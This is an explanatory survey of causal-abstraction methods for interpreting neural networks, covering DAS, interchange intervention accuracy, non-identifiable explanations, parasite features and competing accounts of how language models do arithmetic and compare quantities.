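The equality network is a correlational learner. Training only reduced its prediction error on sets of four objects labeled with the correct answers. It was not told to compare the pairs separately, but the network learned to implement a causal model in which the relation within each pair is an intermediate cause of the answer.

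A network trained on correlations can implement a causal model of a task's steps, so explaining the network with such a model is not a contradiction. Training rewarded the network for capturing correlations, and the causal model describes the computation that resulted. The evidence for the model comes from interventions on the network, not from the training data.

The arrows in such a model lead from one step of the computation to the next, so the explanation is a model-level claim. A causal model of a pneumonia predictor that included the asthma rule could pass every interchange intervention and still be wrong about patients. This is easy to overlook with hierarchical equality, because the definition of the task determines the right answer and there are no further facts about the world for the network to get wrong.

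### Alpaca and the price range

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) extended the method from small, specially trained networks to Alpaca, an early instruction-following model with 7 billion parameters. They gave Alpaca a price range and an amount, and told it to answer "yes" only if the amount fell within the range. It was right 85% of the time. Their version of the method, Boundless DAS, learns the number of dimensions along with the rotation, because each layer produces 4,096 activations per token and trying every possible number would have been impractical.

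The four causal models being compared all give the correct answer for every range and amount, so only interventions on internal variables can tell them apart.

| Causal model | Internal variables | IIA with a random rotation | Highest IIA found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | Whether the amount is above the lower bound | about 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Both bounds | Whether it is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper one | about 0.50 | 0.86 |
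| Midpoint | The midpoint of the range, for comparing the amount's distance with half the range's width | about 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Whole range | The two bounds as a single unit | about 0.60 | 0.72 |

For example, suppose the base input has an amount of $1 and a range from $2 to $6, while the source input has an amount of $8 and a range from $3 to $7. The right answer to both is "no". The source amount is above its lower bound and the base amount is below its upper bound, so if we copy the lower-bound variable from the source into the base, the first two causal models predict "yes".

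Wu and colleagues conclude that Alpaca checks the amount against the bounds. The first two causal models are compatible because the first doesn't specify how the network handles the upper bound. Each figure in the last column is the highest over many layers and positions in the text. This raises the figures for all four hypotheses, but those for the first two are still much higher than the others. The successful alignments also needed only 5% to 10% of a layer's dimensions.

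Tests on new material are stronger evidence, because a rotation with millions of adjustable numbers might fit its training examples by accident. Wu and colleagues learned an alignment on the range from $5.49 to $8.49 and applied it unchanged to the range from $2.51 to $5.51. The IIA was 0.94 on the first range and 0.95 on the second. It was 0.83 when they put irrelevant text before the question, and also when they asked for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no". They then ran the search on a network of the same design with random weights, which could not do the task. The search found alignments with an IIA of up to 0.69, close to the 0.66 that comes from always giving the most common answer, but their IIA fell to zero in every test on new material.

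Wu and colleagues write that an IIA of 100% would identify a correct causal structure, though perhaps not the only one. Failure to find an alignment is less conclusive, because the researcher may not have thought of the right causal model, or the network may store the variable in a way that no rotation can isolate. The paper on computational explanation mentions small networks, trained to repeat sequences, in which the direction of a pattern encodes a symbol and its size encodes the symbol's position. More flexible maps would catch such cases, but if the maps are unrestricted, the relation becomes trivial, as Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025).

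### Results from 2025 and 2026

DAS remains the leading method for locating the variables of a given causal model in a network. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that look inside language models, compared several such methods, and DAS consistently came first, partly because it was the only one that learned its features from the causal model's predictions. The benchmark also tested sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's activations into many features without reference to any hypothesis. These features generally worked no better than single neurons. No method found more than weak evidence for the variable that carries the one in two-digit addition.

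The benchmark's creators invited others to improve on these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that one team entered the competition for locating causal variables, with two methods that extend DAS.

Researchers have also used DAS to find out how large models perform tasks when their training did not prescribe a method. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) concludes that Llama, Meta's language model, uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about concepts that repeat in a cycle. Clock arithmetic would also have given the correct answers, so researchers could not have identified the model's method from its answers alone.

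### What an imperfect score leaves open

The match is seldom perfect outside small, clean tasks. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues therefore define approximate abstraction, which requires choosing how to measure the difference between the translated low-level state and the high-level state, how often to try each intervention, and how to combine the results into one number. One of their examples compares ordinary addition with a causal model that adds only multiples of ten. For 17 + 25, the causal model drops the last digits and gets 10 + 20 = 30, whereas the true total, 42, translates to 40. The causal model is off by ten whenever the last digits add up to ten or more, which is true of 45 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits. The same mismatch can be described as 55% agreement, an average error of 4.5 or a maximum error of 10.

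IIA is the version that averages exact agreement between outputs. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) objects that IIA uses only the causal model's output and ignores its variables, mechanisms and graph. The BERT experiment shows how much IIA can miss even when it is 100%.

An IIA of 85% can overstate how often an explanation is correct, because with two possible answers, a wrong explanation often predicts the right one by luck. If an explanation were correct for some pairs of inputs and no better than a coin toss for the rest, an IIA of 85% would mean that it was correct for only 70% of the pairs. The failures might also come from the network's own mistakes, so Wu and colleagues tested Alpaca on only the questions that it answered correctly. The IIA for the causal model with both bounds rose only from 0.86 to 0.88, so most of the failures have some other source. Some may come from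 the intervention itself, since a swap combines parts of two runs and can create an internal state that no ordinary input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examines this problem.

The failures can also follow a pattern. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained the 2019 language model GPT-2 small to judge whether statements of the form "(P and Q) or R" are true, where each part is true half the time. They looked for the final answer in the network's middle layers and found a candidate in layer 7 with an IIA of about 0.78. They then sorted the inputs into two groups within which almost every swap worked. "P and Q" was false in one group and true in the other.

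This pattern suggests that the subspace held only R. If "P and Q" is false for both inputs, the answer is R, so copying R is as good as copying the answer. If "P and Q" is true for both, the answer is "true" whatever the value of R. Swaps between the two groups fail whenever R is false in the source, because the output then depends on the base's own value for "P and Q". A subspace that held only R would have an IIA of 0.81, close to the observed 0.78. That average combined nearly perfect results within each group with results no better than chance between them. Li and colleagues added "P and Q" to the causal model as a separate variable, found a nearly perfect match for it, and recovered the whole structure by repeating the procedure.

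Explaining a network can also require different causal models for different inputs. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers, X, Y and Z. They could locate each number separately up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. In the layers between, a causal model that adds X and Y first matched the network better than models that start with another pair, probably because the network reads left to right and processes Y without access to Z. But none of the partial sums matched perfectly, and the researchers infer that a single layer represents different quantities for different inputs.

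Pîslar and colleagues therefore built a combined causal model that uses one set of intermediate steps for some inputs, another set for others, and none where nothing fits. Leaving out the steps is always possible, because a causal model that goes straight from input to output has no steps that could fail to match the network's. An explanation can therefore reach a high IIA by covering, or assigning steps to, only a few inputs. The network may handle the remaining inputs with heuristics rather than any single algorithm. Pîslar and colleagues measure an explanation's strength by the number of inputs it covers, and they find a trade-off between strength and IIA. On the addition task and a logic task, the combined models covered more inputs than any single causal model at every level of IIA.

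## Incompatible causal models that fit the same network

A causal model with an IIA of 100% on every input would seem to establish how a network works only if no rival model scores equally well. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the evidence determines a single value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in this sense. They trained networks small enough for a computer to list the candidate explanations and test each one.

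### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1, and then searched for explanations in two ways.

In the first search, Méloux and colleagues started from the network. They ran every possible circuit, meaning a subset of the neurons and connections, with everything else deleted, and kept those that still computed XOR without error. For each of these circuits, they listed the ways of reading its neurons as logic gates, such as "and" or "or", that agreed with the neurons' activations. In the second search, they started from an algorithm and looked for neurons that matched its internal variables, using IIA as the test. They tested two of the 56 different formulas for XOR that a network of this depth can implement.

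| Starting point | What they counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| The network | Circuits that compute XOR with no error | 85 |
| The network | Readings as logic gates, average per circuit | 535.8 |
| The network | Circuits with a reading, in total | 45,543 |
| An algorithm | Algorithms with perfect IIA, out of two tested | 2 |
| An algorithm | Places in the network where one of the two fits perfectly | 159 |

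A network built by hand shows how two algorithms can both fit. Its inputs are a and b, and its first layer computes

p = max(0, a − b), q = max(0, b − a), r = max(0, a + b − 1).

Its second layer computes s = p + q + r and t = r, and the network outputs "yes" if s − t exceeds 0.5. One algorithm for XOR checks whether a is on without b and whether b is on without a, and outputs "yes" if either is true. Another checks whether at least one input is on and whether both are, and outputs "yes" if only the first is true. Both algorithms have an IIA of 100% if we match the first one's variables with p and q, and the second one's with s and t. For example, copying t from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (1, 0) makes s − t equal to 0, so the network outputs "no", as the second algorithm predicts.

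Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they attribute the same behaviour to different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. The two explanations above are incompatible by this definition, but a longer explanation could include both as successive stages, because the second layer computes its quantities from the first. Two circuits that differ by a single connection also count as separate explanations. The totals therefore exaggerate how much the explanations disagree, though they do show that the usual tests don't narrow the explanations down to one.

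When Méloux and colleagues trained similar networks on various logic gates, widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 when they started from the network, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from an algorithm. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match with an algorithm, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates.

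Nobody can run such a count on a large model, but Méloux and colleagues trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 error-free circuits in its last few layers alone. Any circuit that works for the earlier layers could continue into any of these. They concede that the problem might disappear in language models, but think anyone who expects this should show why.

### The any-network, any-algorithm theorem

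In these searches, each variable had to match whole neurons. DAS also allows rotations of a layer's activations, and the definition of causal abstraction allows far more. Sutter and colleagues considered alignment maps that can relabel a layer's activation states in any way that keeps different states different. They proved that such maps can match any algorithm for a task perfectly with any network that performs the task, under five assumptions:

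1. The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, and for each possible output, some activation state makes the network give that output without a tie.
4. The network is large enough for each of the algorithm's variables to have its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
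5. The network gives the correct output for every input.

By definition, an algorithm for the task also gives the correct output for every input, so it agrees with the network on all outputs. The theorem applies to the choice between algorithms that solve the same task, which interchange interventions are meant to settle. It doesn't show that a network that adds can be matched with an algorithm that multiplies.

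A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose there are 16 possible inputs and the algorithm has one internal variable. The layer we examine then has 16 ordinary activation states, one for each input. The alignment map can assign any coordinates to these states, so let it map the state for input 7 to (7, 7), the state for input 3 to (3, 3), and so on. The first coordinate represents the algorithm's variable and the second represents everything else. Each coordinate identifies the input on its own, so we can look up the variable's value from the first.

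Suppose input 7 is the base and input 3 is the source. Copying the first coordinate gives (3, 7), which no ordinary run produces, so we can still choose which activation state the map assigns to it. The two numbers determine the algorithm's answer after the matching swap, so we choose an unused activation state from which the network gives that answer. Such states exist by the third assumption, and there are enough for all 240 mixed pairs. If the base and the source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, and the answer is right by the fifth assumption. The IIA is therefore 100% for any algorithm we choose.

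The full proof does this layer by layer and allows infinitely many inputs. Unused states never run out because the inputs can be numbered, while there are too many real-valued activation states to number. The alignment map is in effect a lookup table of the algorithm's answers, and the network only has to be able to produce each answer. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting and add that the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data.

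### Perfect scores on untrained language models

Sutter and colleagues used reversible neural networks as alignment maps to see what can be learned in practice. They tested Pythia, a family of language models with copies saved throughout training, on sentences in which one person gives something to another. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named.

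Of the four model sizes, only the two largest, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet the IIA was 100% for all four sizes when the weights were random. The largest model began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer alignment map gave a nearly perfect IIA at every stage of training. With a linear map, the IIA rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy and was nearly perfect only at the end.

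The random models don't satisfy the theorem's fifth assumption, so the theorem doesn't guarantee these results. A model with random weights can't identify who received the mango, so the alignment map must have learned to supply the answer. It learned this only for the names it was trained on, since the IIA was low when the test sentences used other names.

Sutter and colleagues also repeated the hierarchical equality experiment, in which a network decides whether two pairs of objects both match or both differ. With rotations, the IIA for the relation within each pair fell sharply in the third layer, which would suggest that the network had already combined the relations by then. The drop disappeared with more flexible maps, so a conclusion about where a network computes something can depend on the researcher's choice of map. IIA for the causal model that stores only the first object's identity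 stayed near chance with every kind of map, probably because the reversible network was too small.

### Putnam's rock and Chalmers's reply

Geiger and colleagues point out in their paper on computational explanation that the theorem strengthens an argument philosophers already knew. In 1988, Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a simple machine that steps through a fixed set of states. Suppose a rock passes through four physical states, r₁ to r₄, as it warms in the sun, and the automaton alternates between A and B. If we define A as "r₁ or r₃" and B as "r₂ or r₄", the rock goes through A, B, A, B. John Searle similarly argued in 1992 that the wall behind him was running a word processor. If every object runs every program, we learn nothing about a brain or a computer from the claim that it runs a particular program.

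David Chalmers replied that to implement a program, an object must not only go through the right sequence of states but also behave as the program requires in situations that didn't arise. The rock has no states that would respond to a different input in the right way. It also fails Chalmers's second requirement, that the program's state have several components, each realised in its own part of the object, with causal relations between the parts that mirror the program's.

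The networks in the theorem appear to meet the requirement for matching causal structure. Every variable has its own coordinate, and the network responds correctly to every swap, including swaps that create situations no input would produce. Each coordinate is a complicated function of the whole layer. A rotated direction is also a function of the whole layer, though a much simpler one, so denying that the coordinates are real parts on this ground would also exclude the rotated directions that most DAS results depend on. To rule out the lookup table and keep the rotations, we need a reason to prefer simple functions, and the requirement doesn't provide one.

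### Parasite features

Even simple maps can produce a false match. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe how a linear map can pass the test by connecting two things that the network keeps apart. They imagine a language model that correctly chooses "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. They add a neuron that records whether the subject is masculine or feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the model's behaviour is unchanged.

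In this example, the first coordinate is grammatical number (−1 for singular, +1 for plural) and the second is the gender neuron (−3 for masculine, +3 for feminine). The base, "the man", is then (−1, −3), and the source, "the woman", is (−1, +3). We replace the base's position along the diagonal, the direction in which both coordinates increase equally, with the source's. The coordinates sum to −4 for the base and 2 for the source, so we add 3 to each of the base's coordinates, which gives (2, 0). This moves number from −1 to +2, so the model now outputs "are", even though both subjects are singular.

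| Base | Source | Base after the swap | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man (−1, −3) | The woman (−1, +3) | (2, 0) | are |
| The woman (−1, +3) | The man (−1, −3) | (−4, 0) | is |
| The man (−1, −3) | The boy (−1, −3) | (−1, −3) | is |

A researcher who looked only at these swaps would conclude that the model gives feminine subjects plural verbs. The swaps copy information from a neuron the model never uses into a direction it does use. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature.

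The diagonal is a rotated axis, so ordinary DAS could find it. With a rotation, however, the inert neuron needs a large range. If it took the values −1 and +1, the swap would move number only from −1 to 0, on the border between singular and plural. Other linear maps don't have this limitation. When we swap one coordinate under a linear map, the new activations are

h_new = h_b + (r · (h_s − h_b)) w,

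where h_b and h_s are the activations for the base and the source. The direction r determines what the swap reads, and the direction w determines where it writes. A rotation forces r and w to be the same, whereas an invertible linear map only requires r · w = 1. We can therefore read gender alone, with r = (0, 1), and write to both coordinates, with w = (1, 1). Even with gender values of −1 and +1, the swap then moves number from −1 to +1.

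Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever one direction in the layer separates the inputs into two groups and another controls the output, provided that the groups are compact and far enough apart. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. Trained models often have directions that record facts about the input that are irrelevant to the current task, so they don't need an artificial neuron.

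### Verbs and two-digit sums

Sutter and colleagues looked for parasite features in real models using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotates the whole layer, then applies a linear transformation to two of the new coordinates. They first trained it to make the subject's gender control the verb's number in a billion-parameter version of Pythia. The trained map had a strong effect in many layers, generally stronger than a rotation alone.

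They repeated the test on two other models and measured how much a swap changed the odds of a plural verb against a singular one. In the best layer of Qwen2 (1.5 billion parameters), a swap changed the odds about 17-fold with the new map and 8-fold with a rotation. In GPT-2 medium, a swap changed them about 13-fold with a rotation alone. So limiting the search to rotations, as researchers normally do, doesn't reliably exclude parasites.

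The hypothesis that gender controls verb number in English is implausible and easy to refute. If we replace "man" with "woman" in the sentence and leave the network alone, the verb stays singular. Two-digit addition is more worrying because the false match there supports a reasonable hypothesis. A model that adds the way children learn to would have an internal variable for carrying the one. If we copy that variable from 18 + 11, which doesn't carry, into 27 + 64, which does, the answer should fall from 91 to 81.

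Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, answers over 99% of such sums correctly, but earlier searches with rotations had not found a convincing carry variable in it. The new map produced swaps that changed the tens digit as predicted. Sutter and colleagues then gave two reasons to think that it had not found the model's own carry variable:

- They removed the two-dimensional subspace that the map used, and accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random subspaces of the same size left it at 99.12% on average.
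- They trained the map to use the same carry signal to change the answer by 1, 2 or any other number up to 9, instead of by 10. It succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for every number.

The second result is stronger evidence than the first. No method of addition changes the answer by 7 when a sum carries, so the map must have created that connection, and it could have created the connection to 10 in the same way. The first result is weaker because later layers can compensate for damage, as McGrath and colleagues found with attention layers. Llama may still have a carry variable elsewhere, perhaps in a non-linear form.

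This case is harder to settle by changing the input than the case of gender, because we can't change whether a sum carries without changing its digits, and in an ordinary sum the digits determine both the carry and the answer. Tests on unfamiliar material may not help either. In another experiment, the map used whether a sentence was about food or entertainment to control whether Llama judged it positive or negative. With nouns and adjectives that the map had not been trained on, the swap still made the intended judgement about 37 times more probable relative to the other.

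### The earlier dispute over interpretability illusions

Researchers had already argued about a closely related problem. Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 of "interpretability illusions", in which a swap activates a part of the network that is normally dormant. Their case also has two directions: an inert one that separates the inputs but has no effect on the output, and a dormant one that would affect the output but has the same value for every ordinary input. Suppose the dormant direction always has the value 0, and the inert one is −3 for some inputs and +3 for others. Writing the dormant value first, a swap along the diagonal between the two directions can turn (0, −3) into (3, 0). This changes the output, so the diagonal appears to hold the variable. Makelov and colleagues argue that this misrepresents the mechanism because the network doesn't normally use that pathway.

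Wu and colleagues defended DAS in a reply. According to Sutter and colleagues, the reply argued that a genuine variable can also lie partly in directions that later layers ignore. In the two-neuron network that computes "and", for example, the answer depends only on h₁ + h₂, so raising one neuron and lowering the other by the same amount has no effect. Yet the direction that encodes the first input, 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂, lies partly along such a change. A swap that uses an ignored direction is therefore not necessarily an illusion. Méloux and colleagues report that Wu and colleagues also argued that an explanation found with DAS still lets researchers predict and control the network, whichever pathway the swap uses.

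Méloux and colleagues think the dispute disappears once both sides say what they want from an explanation. The swap is acceptable to someone who wants to control the output, but not to someone who wants to know how the network normally produces it.

Parasite features make a false match harder to detect. Makelov and colleagues' swaps push the dormant direction to values it never has in ordinary use, which a researcher could notice. In the agreement example, the network regularly uses the number direction for plural sentences, so the swap may leave the network in a fairly normal state, though one that doesn't belong to that sentence. Sutter and colleagues call parasites unfaithful because they connect two directions that are causally independent in the model. They admit that this independence is hard to define for a neural network and offer only conditions they think are generally sufficient,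 such as the two directions concerning unrelated features of the training data.

### Restricting the alignment map

One response is to allow only simple maps, as most researchers already do. This excludes the lookup table in the theorem, and there is some evidence that researchers lose little by it. Geiger and colleagues know of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly. But linear maps alone would miss the variables in the small networks that repeat sequences.

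The restriction to linear maps also assumes part of what researchers want to find out, which is how networks store information. Sutter and colleagues found it suggestive that linear maps followed Pythia's progress during training while flexible maps scored well throughout, but they couldn't turn this intuition into a formal argument. They note that the same question about simple and flexible methods came up earlier, when researchers trained small classifiers to read information from a network's activations, and that nobody settled it. The restriction also doesn't exclude parasite features. Preferring the smallest explanation doesn't solve the problem either, since Méloux and colleagues found that it couldn't single out one explanation in their networks.

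In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two networks use the same algorithm without identifying that algorithm. Their method makes variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task, then checks whether the two sets of variants have equally similar activations, allowing for linear transformations. On the task of identifying who receives an object, Pythia models resembled one another closely (average score 0.73), as did GPT-2 models (0.92), but the average between the two families was 0.13. This agrees with earlier studies, which found different circuits in the two families. However, the method's measure of similarity is still linear. The method also needs a circuit to start from, and Méloux and colleagues' results suggest that there may be many.

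### Accepting several explanations

Another response is to accept more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues note that physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Similarly, an engineer who wants to change a network's output could use whichever explanation makes the change easiest. In the hand-built XOR network, the explanation in terms of p and q correctly predicts what happens when we overwrite p, and the one in terms of s and t correctly predicts what happens when we overwrite s.

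Anyone who accepts this response can no longer say that a network does not work in a certain way. An auditor may need to know whether a hiring model decides partly by estimating an applicant's age. If one perfect explanation includes a variable for age and another doesn't, knowing that each is useful for some purpose doesn't answer the auditor's question. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests for people who need a single answer. An explanation would have to account for all of the network's states and justify in causal terms any part it leaves out.

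### Implementing an algorithm and being explained by it

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem's conclusion. If some alignment map correctly predicts the result of every swap, they are willing to say that the network implements the algorithm, however strange the map. Because of those predictions, the map also meets Woodward's standard for an explanation. They even read the proof as a method for controlling a network with any algorithm one chooses. But they deny that every algorithm a network implements explains what the network does.

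They illustrate the difference with hierarchical equality, where the natural algorithm checks whether each pair of symbols matches and then compares the two results. A circuit could instead compute the final answer from all four symbols in a single step and separately record whether the first pair matches. No component checks the second pair, but we can work out whether it matches from the record and the answer, because the answer is "yes" exactly when both pairs match or both differ. With this translation, the circuit counts as implementing the natural algorithm. But the corresponding interventions are awkward, because to pretend that the first pair differs, we have to replace the function that computes the answer with one that returns "yes" when the second pair differs.

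Many people would deny that this circuit really follows the natural algorithm. Geiger and colleagues think this intuition is about explanation. We usually want to predict what a system will do with new inputs or after more training, not just explain a fixed list of inputs and outputs. If a child compares each pair separately, we expect the child to cope when arrows replace one of the pairs, provided the child can tell "up" from "down", because the rest of the procedure stays the same. We have no such reason to expect the translated circuit to cope, because its function for the answer would have to handle each new combination of four symbols.

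The same reasoning applies to Alpaca and the price range. A model that has learned to compare an amount with two bounds should also work for prices in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira, while a lookup table built for one set of inputs has no entries for the new ones. Geiger and colleagues cite work in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how models would behave on such variations.

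An algorithm that a network only approximately implements can also explain it better than one it implements exactly. Suppose a network compares pairs correctly, except that it wrongly treats two symbols as the same. The algorithm it implements exactly includes this mistake as a rule. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler algorithm, without the mistake, may explain more. It lets us say that the network misrepresents those two symbols, and it may be a better guide to the network's behavior on other inputs.

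This response weakens the claim that a network implements an algorithm, because with no limit on the map, the claim means little more than that the two give the same outputs. It also makes the quality of an explanation depend on which new inputs we care about, so an algorithm might explain a network for one purpose but not for another. Geiger and colleagues expect that the right restrictions on maps will differ between kinds of system and task.

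Comparing predictions can't always distinguish the candidate models either. XOR has only four inputs, and every correct algorithm gives the same outputs for them, so Méloux and colleagues' explanations could make different predictions only on noisy versions of those inputs. Two-digit addition has more inputs, but every correct method gives the same sums, with or without a carry variable. To learn which method Llama uses, a researcher would need inputs on which the methods lead to different errors, such as longer sums or an unfamiliar notation.

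## Networks that combine heuristics where the explanation posits one algorithm

A network's errors matter because a wrong account of the network can still predict most of its outputs. Suppose a program writes sums from left to right and looks only at the two tens digits to decide whether to carry into the hundreds. For 147 + 291, it finds 4 + 9 = 13 and carries, which is right. For 147 + 255, it finds 4 + 5 = 9 and doesn't carry, but the units add up to 12, which raises the tens to 10. The program outputs 302 instead of 402. It makes this mistake only when the tens digits add up to 9, which is true of 10 of the 100 possible pairs, and the units carry, which is true of 45 of the 100 pairs. The school method of addition therefore predicts the program's hundreds digit for 95.5% of random sums, although the program doesn't follow that method.

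*The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) concludes that language models rely on a similar one-digit lookahead, which is highly accurate when they add two numbers but fails when a relevant carry starts further along. Such a rule is a heuristic, meaning it gives the right answer for many inputs but not all. Networks may also combine many heuristics, which agree on easy inputs and so produce the same outputs as a single correct algorithm on those inputs.

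### A bag of heuristics for arithmetic

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues argue that language models do arithmetic by combining heuristics rather than using one algorithm. They studied four models, mainly the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. That model treats each number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it has to produce the whole answer in one step.

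The researchers gave the model prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced the output of one component at a time with that component's output on another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position. There, the MLP layers in the second half of the network, which process each position separately, produce the answer. When the researchers kept only the components that mattered and set the rest to their average activity, the model retained 96% of its performance, measured by the score of the correct answer. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of these later layers were enough.

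Many of these neurons respond to recognisable patterns. One is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the result leaves a certain remainder after division. A few such patterns can be enough to identify the answer. For 226 − 68, only three numbers from 150 to 180 end in 8, and of these only the correct answer, 158, leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. In the network, each neuron adds a little to the scores of the numbers that fit its pattern, and the number with the highest total becomes the answer.

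Nikankin and colleagues assigned a neuron to a heuristic if the prompts that activated it most overlapped sufficiently with the prompts that fit the heuristic. This worked for 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation. But the researchers wrote the list of heuristics themselves after looking at the neurons, and they acknowledge that they may have imposed human categories. Their ablation experiments, in which they switched neurons off, are better evidence:

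- They switched off all the neurons for one heuristic. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%, on prompts that fit the heuristic, and by less on other prompts.
- For each prompt, they switched off neurons from several heuristics that applied to it. This reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons from heuristics that didn't apply.

Prompts that the model got wrong had more applicable neurons on average than prompts it got right, so its mistakes didn't result from a shortage of heuristics. But the applicable neurons on the prompts it got wrong gave the correct answer slightly less support in total.

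### Rival accounts of the same arithmetic

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found that three Llama models use many of the same neurons for arithmetic written in symbols, in Python code and as word problems. When a model solved a problem in one format but not in another, the researchers copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction, while copying random neurons corrected almost none. However, the successful run has largely worked out the answer by these layers, so the copying may simply transfer it. Only 31% of the shared neurons received the same heuristic labels in all three formats, which is another reason to be cautious about what the labels mean.

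Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, instead propose a single algorithm for three models, two of which Nikankin and colleagues also studied. They found that the models represent a number by its position on a line and on several circles, which have 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps. To add, a model would rotate the position on each circle like the hand of a clock. On the 10-step circle, 36 is at 6 and 59 is at 9, and adding them leads to 5. On the 100-step circle, adding them leads to 95.

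When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced GPT-J's activations for a number with the values that this geometry predicts, they recovered most of the effect of restoring the original activations (7.2 against 8.3 on the correct answer's score). They could not find the step that combines the two positions, though they suspect that it uses the identity

cos(a + b) = cos(a)cos(b) − sin(a)sin(b).

They also accept that the clock may be only one of several methods that a model uses together.

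*Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) reports separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds. If we run 347 + 231 and copy in the units group from 261 + 512, the answer should change from 578 to 573. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, such swaps produced exactly the intended answer 51% of the time for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. The groups don't seem to handle carrying. When the copied units came from a sum that carries, the model usually changed the last digit but not the tens digit.

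Baeumel and colleagues suggest that heuristic neurons may be fragments of these groups. In a small sample, a neuron for even results belonged to the units group, and one for results from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds group. The same neuron for even results might also be reading the two-step circle that Kantamneni and Tegmark describe. The three accounts could therefore partly describe the same computation at different levels of detail, but nobody has shown how they fit together. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) describes an algorithmic and a heuristic camp and tries to connect them. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still lists a unified account as an open problem.

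### Comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m

The competing accounts are easier to state for a simpler task. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked seven language models questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?"

On one account, the model converts both quantities to the same scale and compares them. A quantity with number r and a unit s metres long has size log r + log s on a logarithmic scale. This gives 2.04 − 2 = 0.04 for 110 cm and 0.08 + 0 = 0.08 for 1.2 m. The margin is the left quantity's size minus the right one's, here −0.04, so 1.2 m is larger.

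The other account is that the model compares the numbers and the units separately, then adds up the results. For 110 cm against 1.2 m, the larger number favours the left quantity and the larger unit favours the right one. When both cues favour the same side, as with 5 m and 2 cm, the two accounts give the same answer. They can differ when the cues conflict and the quantities are close. If the cues record only which number and which unit is larger, they stay the same when 110 cm is changed to 130 cm, so a model that used only these cues would choose the same side both times and be wrong once.

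The models were accurate when the margin was large and much less accurate when it was near zero. Sasaki and colleagues then fitted linear surrogates to predict how strongly a model preferred the left answer to the right one. The table shows how much of the variance in Qwen3-4B-Base's preference each surrogate explained on new questions about metric lengths. Questions near the boundary have a margin between −0.2 and 0.2, so the larger quantity is at most about 1.6 times the smaller.

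| What the surrogate uses | All questions | Near the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| The correct margin | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Both quantities on a common scale | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| Exact differences between the numbers and between the units | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Only which number and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 |
| Whether the number and unit differences exceed certain thresholds | 0.836 | 0.749 |
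| All the heuristic cues tested | 0.886 | 0.687 |

Near the boundary, the correct margin explains almost none of the variation in the model's preferences, partly because the margin itself hardly varies there. Coarse cues explain about three quarters of that variation, so the errors follow a pattern. Someone who looked only at the margin's score over all questions might miss this and conclude that the model converts units.

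The gap between 0.690 and 0.836 is weaker evidence. When Sasaki and colleagues passed each cue through an S-shaped curve before fitting the surrogate, the correct margin explained more than any other set of cues over all questions, though it still did poorly near the boundary. The main evidence for heuristics therefore comes from the close comparisons.

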